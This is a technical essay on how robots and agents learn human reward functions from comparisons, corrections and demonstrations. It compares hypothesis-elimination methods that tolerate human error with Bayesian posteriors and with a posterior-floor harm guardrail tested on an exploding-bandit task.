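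One defence is that the agent only proposes plans, so the person loses only the time it takes to reject a bad one. That works if the person checks the plan before the agent carries it out and can see what is wrong with it. Amin and colleagues write that a shortfall the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable for someone's taste in coffee but much less convincing for a plan whose harm shows up a year later, and the bound leaves out those cases. In the version with single runs, the agent has also already acted by the time the person checks.

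A low mistake count may be the wrong goal. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study a system that must produce new sentences in an unknown language. They prove that when the list of candidate languages is infinite, making few mistakes conflicts with making the last one early. A learner can limit itself to about log i mistakes when the true language is the i-th candidate, but only by giving up earlier guarantees on when the mistakes stop. A learner that keeps those guarantees makes a number of mistakes proportional to i. Most owners would probably prefer a few extra mistakes in the first week, while they are still watching, to a single mistake years later.

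### Questions that remove the most

Sadigh and colleagues built a system that asks questions instead of waiting for something to go wrong, as the agent in these bounds does. It generates two possible motions for a car in traffic and asks which the person prefers, choosing the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of weights. The cut is soft, since weights that fit the answer badly become less probable but aren't eliminated. In simulated driving, the system approached the right reward faster than systems that didn't choose their questions or couldn't make up new motions.

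Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out, so such robots choose one question at a time. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that this approach has some theoretical guarantees for volume removal because the problem is submodular, which roughly means that questions have diminishing returns.

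But a question can remove a lot of volume without the robot learning anything from the answer. If the robot expects one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the expected share of the volume removed is 2p(1 − p). This is largest, at one half, when the two answers are equally likely, as they are when the person must choose between two identical motions. The person picks at random, and every hypothesis gave each answer a 50% chance, so every hypothesis loses half its weight and their proportions stay the same. This happens in milder form in practice. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning from preferences, reports that volume removal often presents people with very similar motions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* recommends choosing questions by information gain, which balances how much the robot would learn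 from a correct answer against how confidently a person could give one. Letting people answer "about equal" also helps.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) returns to hard cuts. The method finds a central point of the remaining region and constructs a pair of outcomes whose boundary passes through it. For n weights it needs O(n log κ) answers, where κ grows with the size of the starting region and the precision required. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since the method never asks the same question twice. But the method would also miss a wrong answer, because each new boundary passes through the interior of the remaining region. Part of the region survives whichever way the person answers, so the answers remain consistent even after a mistake. The default starting region also excludes all negative weights, on the assumption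 that more of every feature is better. Users who disagree have to change the setting before the first question.

### A push in the right direction

Comparisons require the person to stop and look at two options. Pushing a robot's arm is quicker. Earlier methods used both the strength and the direction of the push, and relied on the assumption that the corrected motion was better than the original. This is hard to ensure once the robot's motion is nearly right, because an ordinary push then overshoots. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) use only the direction. They assume that a small step in that direction would improve the motion, which is true for half of all possible directions, however close the robot is to the right motion.

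Each push rules out every hypothesis on one side of a plane through the robot's current guess. Jin and colleagues keep the exact region that remains, so no excluded hypothesis is readmitted, and place the next guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/d of the region's volume, where d is the number of weights being learned. This guarantees the chosen precision after at most 55 corrections for a simulated pendulum with four weights to learn, and after at most 83 for a robot arm with five.

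Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college also tested the method, using a keyboard to steer a simulated arm around an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor through a gate. They succeeded in 98% of rounds with the arm and 94% with the quadrotor, compared with 80% and 82% for an older method that also used the strength of corrections. A successful round took between three and four corrections on average, against eleven or twelve for the older method.

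The robot needed far fewer than 83 corrections because the round ended after four, when the arm got past the obstacle, whether or not the weights were right. Jin and colleagues observe that the motion usually settles before the weights do. With five weights, four cuts are guaranteed to remove only 59% of the volume. The robot may therefore have learned one good route while many different sets of weights were still possible, and these could produce different routes around the next obstacle.

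The position of the guess makes a large difference to how fast the region shrinks. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes a method by Gollapudi and colleagues that uses the centroid, the point where the region would balance if it were solid. A cut through the centroid leaves at most 63% of the volume, in any number of dimensions. For ten weights, the guarantees compare as follows:

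| Where the cut passes | Most volume left after one cut | Cuts for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the enclosing ellipsoid | 0.956 | 304 |
| Centre of the largest ellipsoid inside | 0.90 | 132 |
| Centroid | 0.63 | 31 |
| Perfect halving | 0.50 | 20 |

### Limiting the total damage

Gollapudi and colleagues also changed the guarantee to bound regret, the sum of all the shortfalls, so that a large mistake counts for more than a small one. With the centroid method, regret over T rounds is O(d log T), a bound that grows slowly but without limit. Their other bound didn't depend on T but was exponential in d.

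In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) proved a limit of order d log d that holds however long learning continues, for sets of options with a particular structure. By September, Sakaue (2026) had proved a limit proportional to √d for any options in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. This is the best possible limit apart from the constant, but the constant was about two million, and there was no proof that the method runs in a reasonable time. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) brought the limit below 13√d with an efficient method. An automated research system built on the Gemini 4 model found the proof.

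Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what a senior colleague chooses. If the senior doctor weighs ten attributes, the junior's shortfalls add up to at most about 40, however many patients they see. A single recommendation can fall short by at most 2 on the same scale, so the guarantee leaves room for about twenty mistakes of the worst possible size. No method could rule out the first of these mistakes, because if the first patient has two opposite treatments available and nothing is yet known about the senior doctor's criterion, any recommendation is a guess. The only way to avoid the risk is to ask before recommending, which the set-up doesn't allow.

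A limit on the total doesn't limit the number of small mistakes either, as Sakaue notes. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that the number of mistakes is finite if options are never nearly tied. The limit grows as 1/γ², where γ is the guaranteed gap.

The method behind the October result never rules a hypothesis out. It keeps a single estimate of the weights and a record of how thoroughly the evidence has tested each direction. Each correction moves the estimate a long way in untested directions and a short way in well-tested ones, and the method then records the correction's direction as more thoroughly tested. In an earlier version, these additions to the record were permanent, so each had to be small, and the regret limit was larger by a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues cancel an addition once the estimate has moved far enough from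 where it was when they made the addition, so they can use much larger ones.

They also show what would happen if the larger increases were permanent and every correction pointed in the same direction because the true weights were a long way off. Each correction would make the next step shorter, and with a hundred attributes the estimate would get at most 30% of the way before stalling. The learner would then make nearly the same mistake in every round, and more corrections wouldn't help. No hypothesis would have been deleted, but the learner would have become too sure too early to reach the true weights.

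This is good evidence that a learner can do very well without deleting any hypotheses, at least as measured by total regret. But a single estimate with a record of how firm it is can't fully replace a region of surviving hypotheses, because it doesn't show which plans are acceptable under all of them. The learner therefore has less to go on when it decides whether to ask first.

All the half-space cuts here also depend on the person's choice being at least as good as the robot's by the person's own standards, though it need not be the best available. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that if the person's choice is worse than the robot's proposal, the cut can remove the true weights. Early on, when the robot's proposals are poor, even a careless choice will usually be better. As the proposals improve, a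 tired person can more easily pick something worse.

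## Human error and cuts that allow for it

Strict cutting works only while the person makes no mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently removes the true reward. If the person gets 1% of answers wrong at random, the true reward has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 strict cuts. At a 10% error rate, the chance is about one in 38,000. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues judge hypotheses on a batch of answers at a time and keep any that contradict no more than a few of the answers.

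### Counting votes

The method, hypothesis space batch cutting, works in rounds. The learner starts by drawing a sample of reward functions from those still in play (16 neural networks in most of the experiments). It plans motions using the sample's average reward, divides them into short segments, and looks for pairs of segments that split the sample. With the standard settings, a pair qualifies only if at least five of the 16 networks prefer each segment. The person answers ten such questions. The learner then counts how many of the answers each hypothesis agrees with, and keeps the hypothesis if

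votes ≥ (1 − γ)N, rounded down,

where N is the number of answers in the batch. The symbol γ (gamma) is the conservativeness level, the share of wrong answers that the learner allows for.

With N = 10 and γ = 0, the cut is strict, and a hypothesis needs all ten votes to stay. With γ = 0.2, it needs eight. If the person gets two answers wrong, the true reward still has eight votes and stays, and the learner doesn't need to identify the wrong answers.

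A cut that allows for errors rules out less. Suppose the household robot asks a batch of three questions, with one error allowed. Two are the earlier questions about tray routes and table settings. The third offers two ways of clearing up, one of which is better by 0.7 for speed and worse by 0.1 for care. An owner with weights (0.3, 0.8) should pick the long tray route, the better table setting and the faster clear-up. If the owner taps the short tray route by mistake, a strict cut leaves a quarter of the square, and the true weights aren't in it. A tolerant cut, which keeps every pair of weights that agrees with at least two answers, leaves half the square, including the true weights. But if the owner makes no mistake, the strict cut leaves about an eighth of the square, while the tolerant cut still leaves half.

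### A bound for people who never err

Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward survives every round if it was in the hypothesis space to begin with and no batch has more than γN false answers. They also prove a limit on the number of questions, but only for a person who always answers truly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward will disagree with the person on at most a share ε of comparisons after a number of questions of order

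ζ (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) log(1/ε).

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis space is. It is the largest number of comparisons for which the hypotheses give every possible combination of answers. The disagreement coefficient, ζ (zeta), measures how widely disagreements can be spread among hypotheses close to the truth. Each batch at least halves the share of comparisons that the surviving hypotheses disagree about, so greater precision takes few extra comparisons. But ζ can be enormous. It equals the number of cases if all cases are equally common and each hypothesis makes a single exception to the correct rule, as in the earlier example.

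When γ is above zero, there is no limit on the number of questions. A designer whose users make mistakes can therefore guarantee that the true reward survives, but not that learning finishes in reasonable time. The bound probably doesn't explain the method's practical success. The reward networks in the experiments have more than 130,000 weights, and flexibility generally grows with the number of weights, yet the learner asked at most 1,500 questions.

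### Six tasks and a simulated person

The experiments covered six simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, getting a humanoid to stand, turning a cube in a robot hand, turning a model bunny in a robot hand, and getting a four-legged robot to rear up on its back legs. In place of a person, a program compared motions using a reward function that the researchers had written. The researchers flipped some of its answers to simulate mistakes. The baseline used the reward-learning approach of PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method. It trained three networks to fit all the answers so far, using the same kind of preference formula as Christiano and colleagues, and never eliminated any hypotheses.

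These are average scores over five runs on three of the tasks. "True reward" is the score when the planner uses the researchers' own function.

| Task | True reward | Baseline, 0% false | Batch cutting, 0% false | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Walk | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Cartpole-Swingup | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

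Batch cutting loses much less than the baseline when answers are unreliable. With no false answers, the baseline is slightly ahead on the cart and pole, but the gap is smaller than the usual spread between runs. Batch cutting also does better on the other three tasks, which Xie and colleagues tested with 0% and 20% false answers, though errors can still lower its score. On the four-legged robot, where the true reward scores -31 and higher is better, batch cutting fell from -44 with no false answers to -76 with 20%, while the baseline fell from -62 to -101.

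I would discount these results a little. The baseline's formula assumes that mistakes about clear differences are rare, and random flips violate that assumption. A baseline with Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers might have closed part of the gap. The learner also got more answers when some were false. On Walker-Walk, for example, it got 1,200 answers at a 20% error rate and 800 at 0%, so its steady scores across error rates partly reflect the extra answers. And in the main experiments Xie and colleagues set γ equal to the actual error rate, which nobody would know for a real person.

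Wrong settings of γ were tested on Walker-Walk, with 20% of the answers false. Performance dropped significantly with γ = 0 but hardly changed with γ = 0.3. This suggests that guessing γ too high is safer than guessing it too low, although the test covered only one task, and 0.3 is too high by only one vote in ten.

### Three errors in a batch of ten

The guarantee limits the errors in every batch, which is much stronger than limiting the average. Xie and colleagues don't calculate how often a person with a steady error rate would break the limit, but the binomial formula is enough to do so. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten has two errors on average, but three or more with probability 0.32. With γ = 0.2, the true reward therefore survives one batch with probability 0.68, and ten with probability 0.68^10, or about 0.02.

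The next table repeats the calculation for other values of γ and shows how much harder each value makes it to rule out false hypotheses. The figures are for the case where every question splits the false hypotheses evenly, so that a typical false hypothesis agrees with each answer half the time.

| γ | Votes needed | True reward survives ten batches | Answers to remove all but a millionth of false hypotheses | True reward survives that long |
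|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0000000002 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.28 | 80 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.72 | 150 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.94 | 300 | 0.83 |

Setting γ to the average error rate is not enough. Even with γ at twice that rate, the true reward would have only a 2% chance of surviving the 120 batches that Walker-Walk took.

Whether the true reward was ruled out in the experiments depends on how Xie and colleagues flipped the labels. They write that they flipped "a random selection" in each batch, but don't say whether the number was fixed. If they flipped exactly two in every ten, no batch exceeded the limit and the guarantee held throughout. If each label had its own 20% chance of being flipped, the true reward was almost certainly ruled out long before the end. The wording fits a fixed number slightly better, but people don't spread their mistakes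 so evenly across batches.

If the labels were flipped independently, the good scores need another explanation. A large neural network can match the true reward almost everywhere and still agree with a few false answers about particular pairs of motions. Such a network can keep enough votes to survive when the true reward does not, and training on it produces nearly as good a walk, so the scores can hide the fact that the true reward was ruled out. A hypothesis with only two weights can't fit individual mistakes in this way, so after enough bad batches no hypothesis would have the votes to survive. An empty set is an obvious sign that γ is too low, but it may never appear when the hypotheses are very flexible.

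### Waiting before deleting

Much of the risk comes from deleting hypotheses after every ten answers, because each batch is another chance for wrong answers to eliminate the true reward. In the table, γ = 0.4 requires 150 answers and leaves the true reward with a 61% chance of surviving. If the learner instead judges all 150 answers together and allows up to 45 contradictions, the true reward has a more than 99% chance of surviving, while fewer than one in a million false hypotheses survive. Before all the answers are in, the learner can use the running tally to choose its questions without deleting anything.

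Half-space cuts can also allow for error by assuming a maximum total number of false responses. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, study a seller who sets prices and sees only whether each customer buys. Some customers behave in ways that don't fit the seller's model. The researchers begin with the case where at most c responses are false, and protect from cuts every list of weights that contradicts at most c responses, which always includes the true weights.

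The protected region can have dents and gaps, so a flat cut might remove part of it. With three or more weights, there may be no safe cut in the direction of any question already asked, however many answers come in. Krishnamurthy and colleagues solve this by cutting in a new direction. Filling in the dents gives the smallest convex shape around the protected region. With d weights, any point in that shape is a blend of at most d + 1 protected points. A response that contradicts the blend must contradict at least one of those points, so the blend has at most c(d + 1) contradictions. A point with more than that lies outside the shape, and a flat cut can separate it from everything protected.

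Finding a safe cut that also removes enough volume takes at most

2dc(d + 1) + 1

answers. That is 13 for two weights and one false answer, but 1,101 for ten weights and five false answers, whereas a strict learner makes a cut after every answer. The full algorithm doesn't need to know c in advance, because it runs several versions in parallel. Its limit on mistakes grows in proportion to the number of false answers, multiplied by d³ and some logarithms.

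*Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (2022) gives a much better limit on mistakes, of order C + d log(1/ε), where C is the number of false answers and a mistake is a guess that misses by more than ε. Its algorithm keeps a density over all the candidate weights instead of a set of consistent ones. A false answer can therefore lower the density on the true weights without ruling them out, and it adds only a constant number of mistakes.

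### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question helps if the person's mistakes are random. A person who is wrong 20% of the time will give a wrong majority in about 10% of cases when asked three times, and in about 2% when asked nine times. Repetition doesn't help with systematic errors, because their cause is still there the next time. Suppose the household robot's owner can't see the vase from the armchair, and picks the faster route whenever two routes differ mainly in how close they pass to the vase. The owner will then answer every such question wrongly, even if asked nine times. If three questions in a batch of ten depend on the vase, a learner with γ = 0.2 is certain to rule out the true weights. After a few such batches, the remaining hypotheses may all imply that the vase doesn't matter. A learner that queries the owner only where its hypotheses differ would then never query the owner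 about the vase again.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the person is looking at. In some tests the simulated person confused motions that looked alike, and in others the errors fell on pairs that the learner could barely tell apart. The learner used RIME, a method for finding and correcting false answers, designed with random flips in mind. With 10% of answers false, the learner scored lower on patterned errors than on random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error pattern. On a simulated running robot with 30% false answers, it scored 473 with random errors and 182 when the errors fell on the pairs it had most trouble telling apart.

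Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. On a walking task with 30% false answers, RIME scored 625 when the errors were tied to large differences in joint torque and 363 when they were random, perhaps because a consistent pattern is easy to detect, though scores varied widely between runs. In another test, a small vision-language model got 46% of questions about balancing a pole wrong, but the agent still learned the task because most of the errors concerned nearly identical images. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. A conservativeness level is a single number, so it can't distinguish a person who confuses nearly equal options from one who never notices the vase if both are wrong equally often.

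Batch cutting may also make errors more common as it goes on. The learner asks about pairs that divide the surviving hypotheses, and as those hypotheses get closer to the truth, more of the pairs will contain two options that the person finds almost equally good. A value of γ that suits the first batch could therefore be too low for the fiftieth.

Some real error rates are too high for any tolerance to accommodate. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers in two datasets of a robot hand moving a pen contradicted the official reward 60% and 55% of the time. In the first dataset, the opposite of the official reward would agree with more answers than the official reward would, so counting votes favours the wrong one at every value of γ. Probably not all of these answers were mistakes, though. The people may have cared about something the official reward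 left out, and the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish that from error.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also go wrong with a person who makes no mistakes, if it misjudges what they could have chosen. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so awkward that even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have shown it any motion will conclude that they like spilling coffee.

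We can calculate the size of this effect with a version of the earlier preference formula that covers more than two options. Suppose the person can keep only none or a quarter of the coffee, and shows the robot a quarter. Let reward run from 0 to 1, and let the person choose fairly reliably (multiply each reward by 5 before taking exponentials). A robot that knows these are the only options finds the demonstration 3.5 times as likely if the person wants the cup upright as if they want it spilled. A robot that believes the person could also have kept half, three-quarters or all of the coffee finds it 12 times as likely if they want it spilled as if they want it upright. More demonstrations make the second robot more confident in the wrong answer, because the joystick is just as awkward every time.

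A demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons between the option the person chose and each one they turned down. If the robot imagines an option that the person never had, it adds a comparison they never made, and the resulting cut can remove the true reward. If it leaves out an option they did have, it only loses a cut. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates their options can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. Underestimating is therefore the cautious choice for elimination, since the robot can still learn more later.

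The robot can't wait for people to reveal their limits, because people try to show it good motions. If the person can tilt the cup or flip it over, and chooses as reliably as in the example, there is at most a 29% chance that 50 demonstrations will include a flip. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed. It adds small disturbances to the demonstration, uses fewer joystick commands, or holds the commands steadier. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

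Ten students tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with a built-in handicap. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and moved better than with a method that assumed any demonstration was possible. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the researchers had designed the handicaps themselves. The protection also depends on whether the person could really have given the alternative demonstrations that the robot invents. Someone with a tremor, for example, might be unable to hold the joystick more steadily, and the robot would then draw conclusions from a choice that this person never had.

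*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways in which a robot can be wrong about a person's options and finds that some of these errors neither help nor harm on average. If a learner deletes hypotheses, however, an error that is harmless on average can still make it delete the true reward in some cases.

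## Bayesian posteriors: when a probability is small enough to ignore

Dewey's agent in *Learning What to Value* never deletes a hypothesis, so it can't delete the true reward. It holds a probability for every utility function in its pool. To choose an action, it considers the futures that the action might lead to, scores each future with every utility function, and averages the scores. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that each score is weighted by the probability its utility function would have if that future came about, which may differ from its current probability.

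That detail gives the agent a reason to ask questions. Suppose the household robot gives the speed-first weights 70% probability and the care-first weights 30%. If it acts at once, its best option is the short route, with an expected reward of 0.675. If it asks the owner first and the answer shows which weights are correct, it can take the short route in the speed-first case and the long route in the care-first case. Its expected reward is then 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.774, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than about 0.1. A planner that averages over its current probabilities does not account for this gain.

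In *Value loading*, Dewey restates each utility function's weight as the probability that the function is correct, given the world the agent is in. In the paper's simplest example, programmers tell an AI that cake is better than death. The example assumes that the AI trusts them completely, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

### Zero times anything

Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplication:

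new probability ∝ old probability × probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner then rescales the results to add up to 1. Evidence can reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero only if the hypothesis gave that evidence zero probability. No later evidence can raise it again, since zero times anything is zero. If the trusted programmers once said "death is better than cake" by mistake, the probability of every utility function that ranks cake higher would drop to zero permanently.

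The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley said that even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese should get one chance in a million, because if you gave it a probability of 0, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

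A strict cut breaks Cromwell's rule. Suppose the owner answers any question wrongly with probability e. The learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that agrees with the answer by 1 − e, and the weight of each that contradicts it by e. If e is zero, these factors are 1 and 0, and the remaining hypotheses are the version space. A learner that makes strict cuts is therefore a Bayesian learner that is certain its owner never errs.

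When e is above zero, a hypothesis that contradicts c out of n answers has a weight of

prior × e^c × (1 − e)^(n − c).

With equal priors, only the number of contradictions matters, as in batch cutting. But the Bayesian learner counts contradictions across all answers, whereas batch cutting restarts the count every ten answers.

### Dividing by nine

A learner can keep every hypothesis and still learn quickly. Suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time, and an answer contradicts hypothesis A but agrees with hypothesis B. The learner multiplies A's weight by 0.1 and B's by 0.9, so the odds of A against B fall by a factor of nine. An answer that contradicts B but agrees with A multiplies the odds by nine, and an answer that both predicted leaves them unchanged. The odds therefore depend on the number of net contradictions, which is the number of answers of the first kind minus the number of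 the second. From even odds, four net contradictions put A below one in a thousand, and seven put it below one in a million.

The true weights (0.3, 0.8) recover from a mistaken answer just as fast. When the owner taps the short tray route by mistake, their odds against the speed-first pair fall to 1 to 9. A correct answer to the same question then brings the odds back to even, and the next correct answer makes them 9 to 1. At a 10% error rate, the first mistake comes at the tenth answer on average. The chance that the true weights ever fall six net contradictions behind a particular false hypothesis is (1/9)^6, or one in 531,441, however many questions the robot asks.

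Still, a robot can't give serious thought to every hypothesis forever, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify when a probability is small enough to ignore.

### A floor under the truth

A good threshold should be low enough that the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to cross it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to find one. Their hypotheses are theories about the world, which can include different readings of what people mean by harm, but the mathematics is the same for value hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below

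δ × its prior.

If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a thousand and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior probability never falls below one in 100,000. Cohen had already published this result in 2022 with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, in work on imitation learning.

The proof is short. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the truth, so that W goes up when the truth looks less likely. For each possible answer z, write T(z) for the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, and M(z) for the learner's own prediction, which is the average over all its hypotheses weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's posterior by T(z)/M(z), so

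new W = old W × M(z) / T(z).

Since T comes from the true hypothesis, answer z really does occur with probability T(z). Averaging over the answers that can occur gives

average new W = old W × sum of T(z) × M(z) / T(z) = old W × sum of M(z) ≤ old W,

because the M(z) are probabilities and add up to at most 1. An unlucky answer can raise W, but on average W never rises. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

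For example, suppose that the truth and one rival each have a probability of one half, so W is 2. The robot asks a question on which the two hypotheses disagree. If the owner answers correctly, which happens with probability 0.9, the truth's probability rises to 0.9 and W falls to 1.11. If the owner answers incorrectly, which happens with probability 0.1, the truth's probability falls to 0.1 and W rises to 10. The average W is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10, which is still 2.

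In the last step, Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that never gains value on average. An investor buys the share at the start and plans to sell it if the price ever reaches 1/δ times what they paid. If the probability of that were greater than δ, the investor would profit on average, which is impossible with such a share. W reaches 1/δ times its starting value exactly when the truth's posterior falls to δ times its prior, so the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

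The floor limits the risk of discarding the true hypothesis over the learner's whole run. This is its main advantage over batch cutting, which introduces that risk again with every batch.

No general proof could raise the floor by much, as Bengio and colleagues show with a two-hypothesis example. The true hypothesis has a prior of 1% and its rival has a prior of 99%. The true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 1%, while the rival gives it 100%. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to about 0.0001, which is δ times its prior for a δ of 1%. It stays there forever, because both hypotheses predict fair coin flips from then on.

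### Which hypotheses still count

Bengio and colleagues use the floor to limit the risk of harm. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, exactly one of which is right. If the committee votes, it may overrule the member who is right and approve something harmful. Following the most worried member is safe, but some theories are barely plausible, so the committee needs a rule for which members to include.

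One option is to keep every hypothesis and multiply the risk of harm it predicts by its posterior. The learner then divides the largest product by δ times the true hypothesis's prior. This gives a valid upper limit on the true risk, but the limit is often too high to be useful. For example, if the largest product comes from a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.5 and a predicted risk of 1%, that product is 0.005. If δ times the true hypothesis's prior is 0.00001, the limit is 500, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

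The better option is a set of hypotheses defined by a threshold, α (alpha). With the hypotheses ranked from most to least probable, a hypothesis belongs to the α-set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose four hypotheses have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The top hypothesis always belongs. The one at 0.3 belongs because 0.3/0.9 is about 0.33. The one at 0.08 doesn't, because 0.08/0.98 is about 0.082, and the one at 0.02 is further below the threshold. Lowering α to 0.05 would include the hypothesis at 0.08.

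The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of α or more is in the set. If α is below δ times the truth's prior, the floor keeps the truth in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the truth is in the set, the highest risk any member predicts is at least the true risk.

A hypothesis outside the set does not affect this estimate, so the learner has eliminated it for that purpose. But the learner can keep updating the hypothesis's probability and return it to the set if later answers raise that probability enough.

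Suppose the robot has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and its designer sets δ at 1% (the right value depends on the stakes). The true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, so α must be below 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. Suppose also that one rival now has nearly all the probability. At a 10% error rate, a hypothesis with five net contradictions has a posterior of about 1/59,049, which is still above the threshold. After a sixth, its posterior is about 1/531,441 and it leaves the set. The table gives the figures for other error rates, with α just below its limit. "Average answers" counts only questions on which the two hypotheses disagree, and assumes that the rival is true.

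| Error rate | Odds divided by | Net contradictions, 1,000 hypotheses | Average answers, 1,000 hypotheses | Net contradictions, 1,000,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (strict cut) | no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 3 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 14 | 35 | 22 |
| 45% | 1.22 | 58 | 580 | 92 |

If the owner is fairly reliable, waiting for six net contradictions doesn't take long, and it gives a 99% chance of never ruling out the true hypothesis. With a thousand times as many hypotheses, the requirement rises only to nine. The wait is long when the owner's answers are barely better than guesses, but then each answer gives any method little information.

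The α-set also compares well with batch cutting. At a 20% error rate, the rule of six votes in ten took 150 answers and had only a 61% chance of keeping the true hypothesis. Under the same conditions, with a million hypotheses and α just below 0.00000001, the α-set typically takes about 140 answers to remove all but a millionth of the false hypotheses, and the true hypothesis has at least a 99% chance of staying in the set throughout. However, the Bayesian learner needs to know the error rate.

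### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Each feature has a hidden weight of 0 or 1 that is the same for every arm, and an arm's average reward is the number of features it has with a weight of 1. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but has to infer the weights from its rewards. There are 1,024 possible lists of weights, all equally likely at the start, so this value-learning problem is almost the same size as the worked example.

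The bandit explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the best arm's expected average reward, so the most rewarding arms are often the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. To keep the risk of one pull below 10%, the arm's average has to be at least 1.28 below the limit. They chose this design to imitate cases where what a user wants to maximize, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

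An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward under its posterior, but a guardrail first removes every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a cut-off, C. If no arms are left, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Whose risk estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α-set | the most pessimistic hypothesis in the α-set | depends strongly on α |
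| Largest product | the hypothesis with the largest posterior × predicted risk | about as conservative as the α-set with a low α |
| Posterior average | all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors | no deaths at low C, frequent deaths at higher C |
| Cheating | the true hypothesis, which the agent doesn't have | almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because it limited the risk of each pull but not the total risk. Twenty-five pulls with a 10% risk each are fatal 93% of the time.

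The largest-product rule comes from a theorem about independent observations from a fixed source. Under those conditions, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior, and from some point on the chosen hypothesis predicts at least as much risk as the true one. The theorem doesn't show how to recognize when that point has come, and it doesn't strictly apply to the bandit, where the agent's choices change as it learns.

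With α close to 0, the α-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at higher values of C, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Raising α increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 reward fell again at high α because so many episodes ended early.

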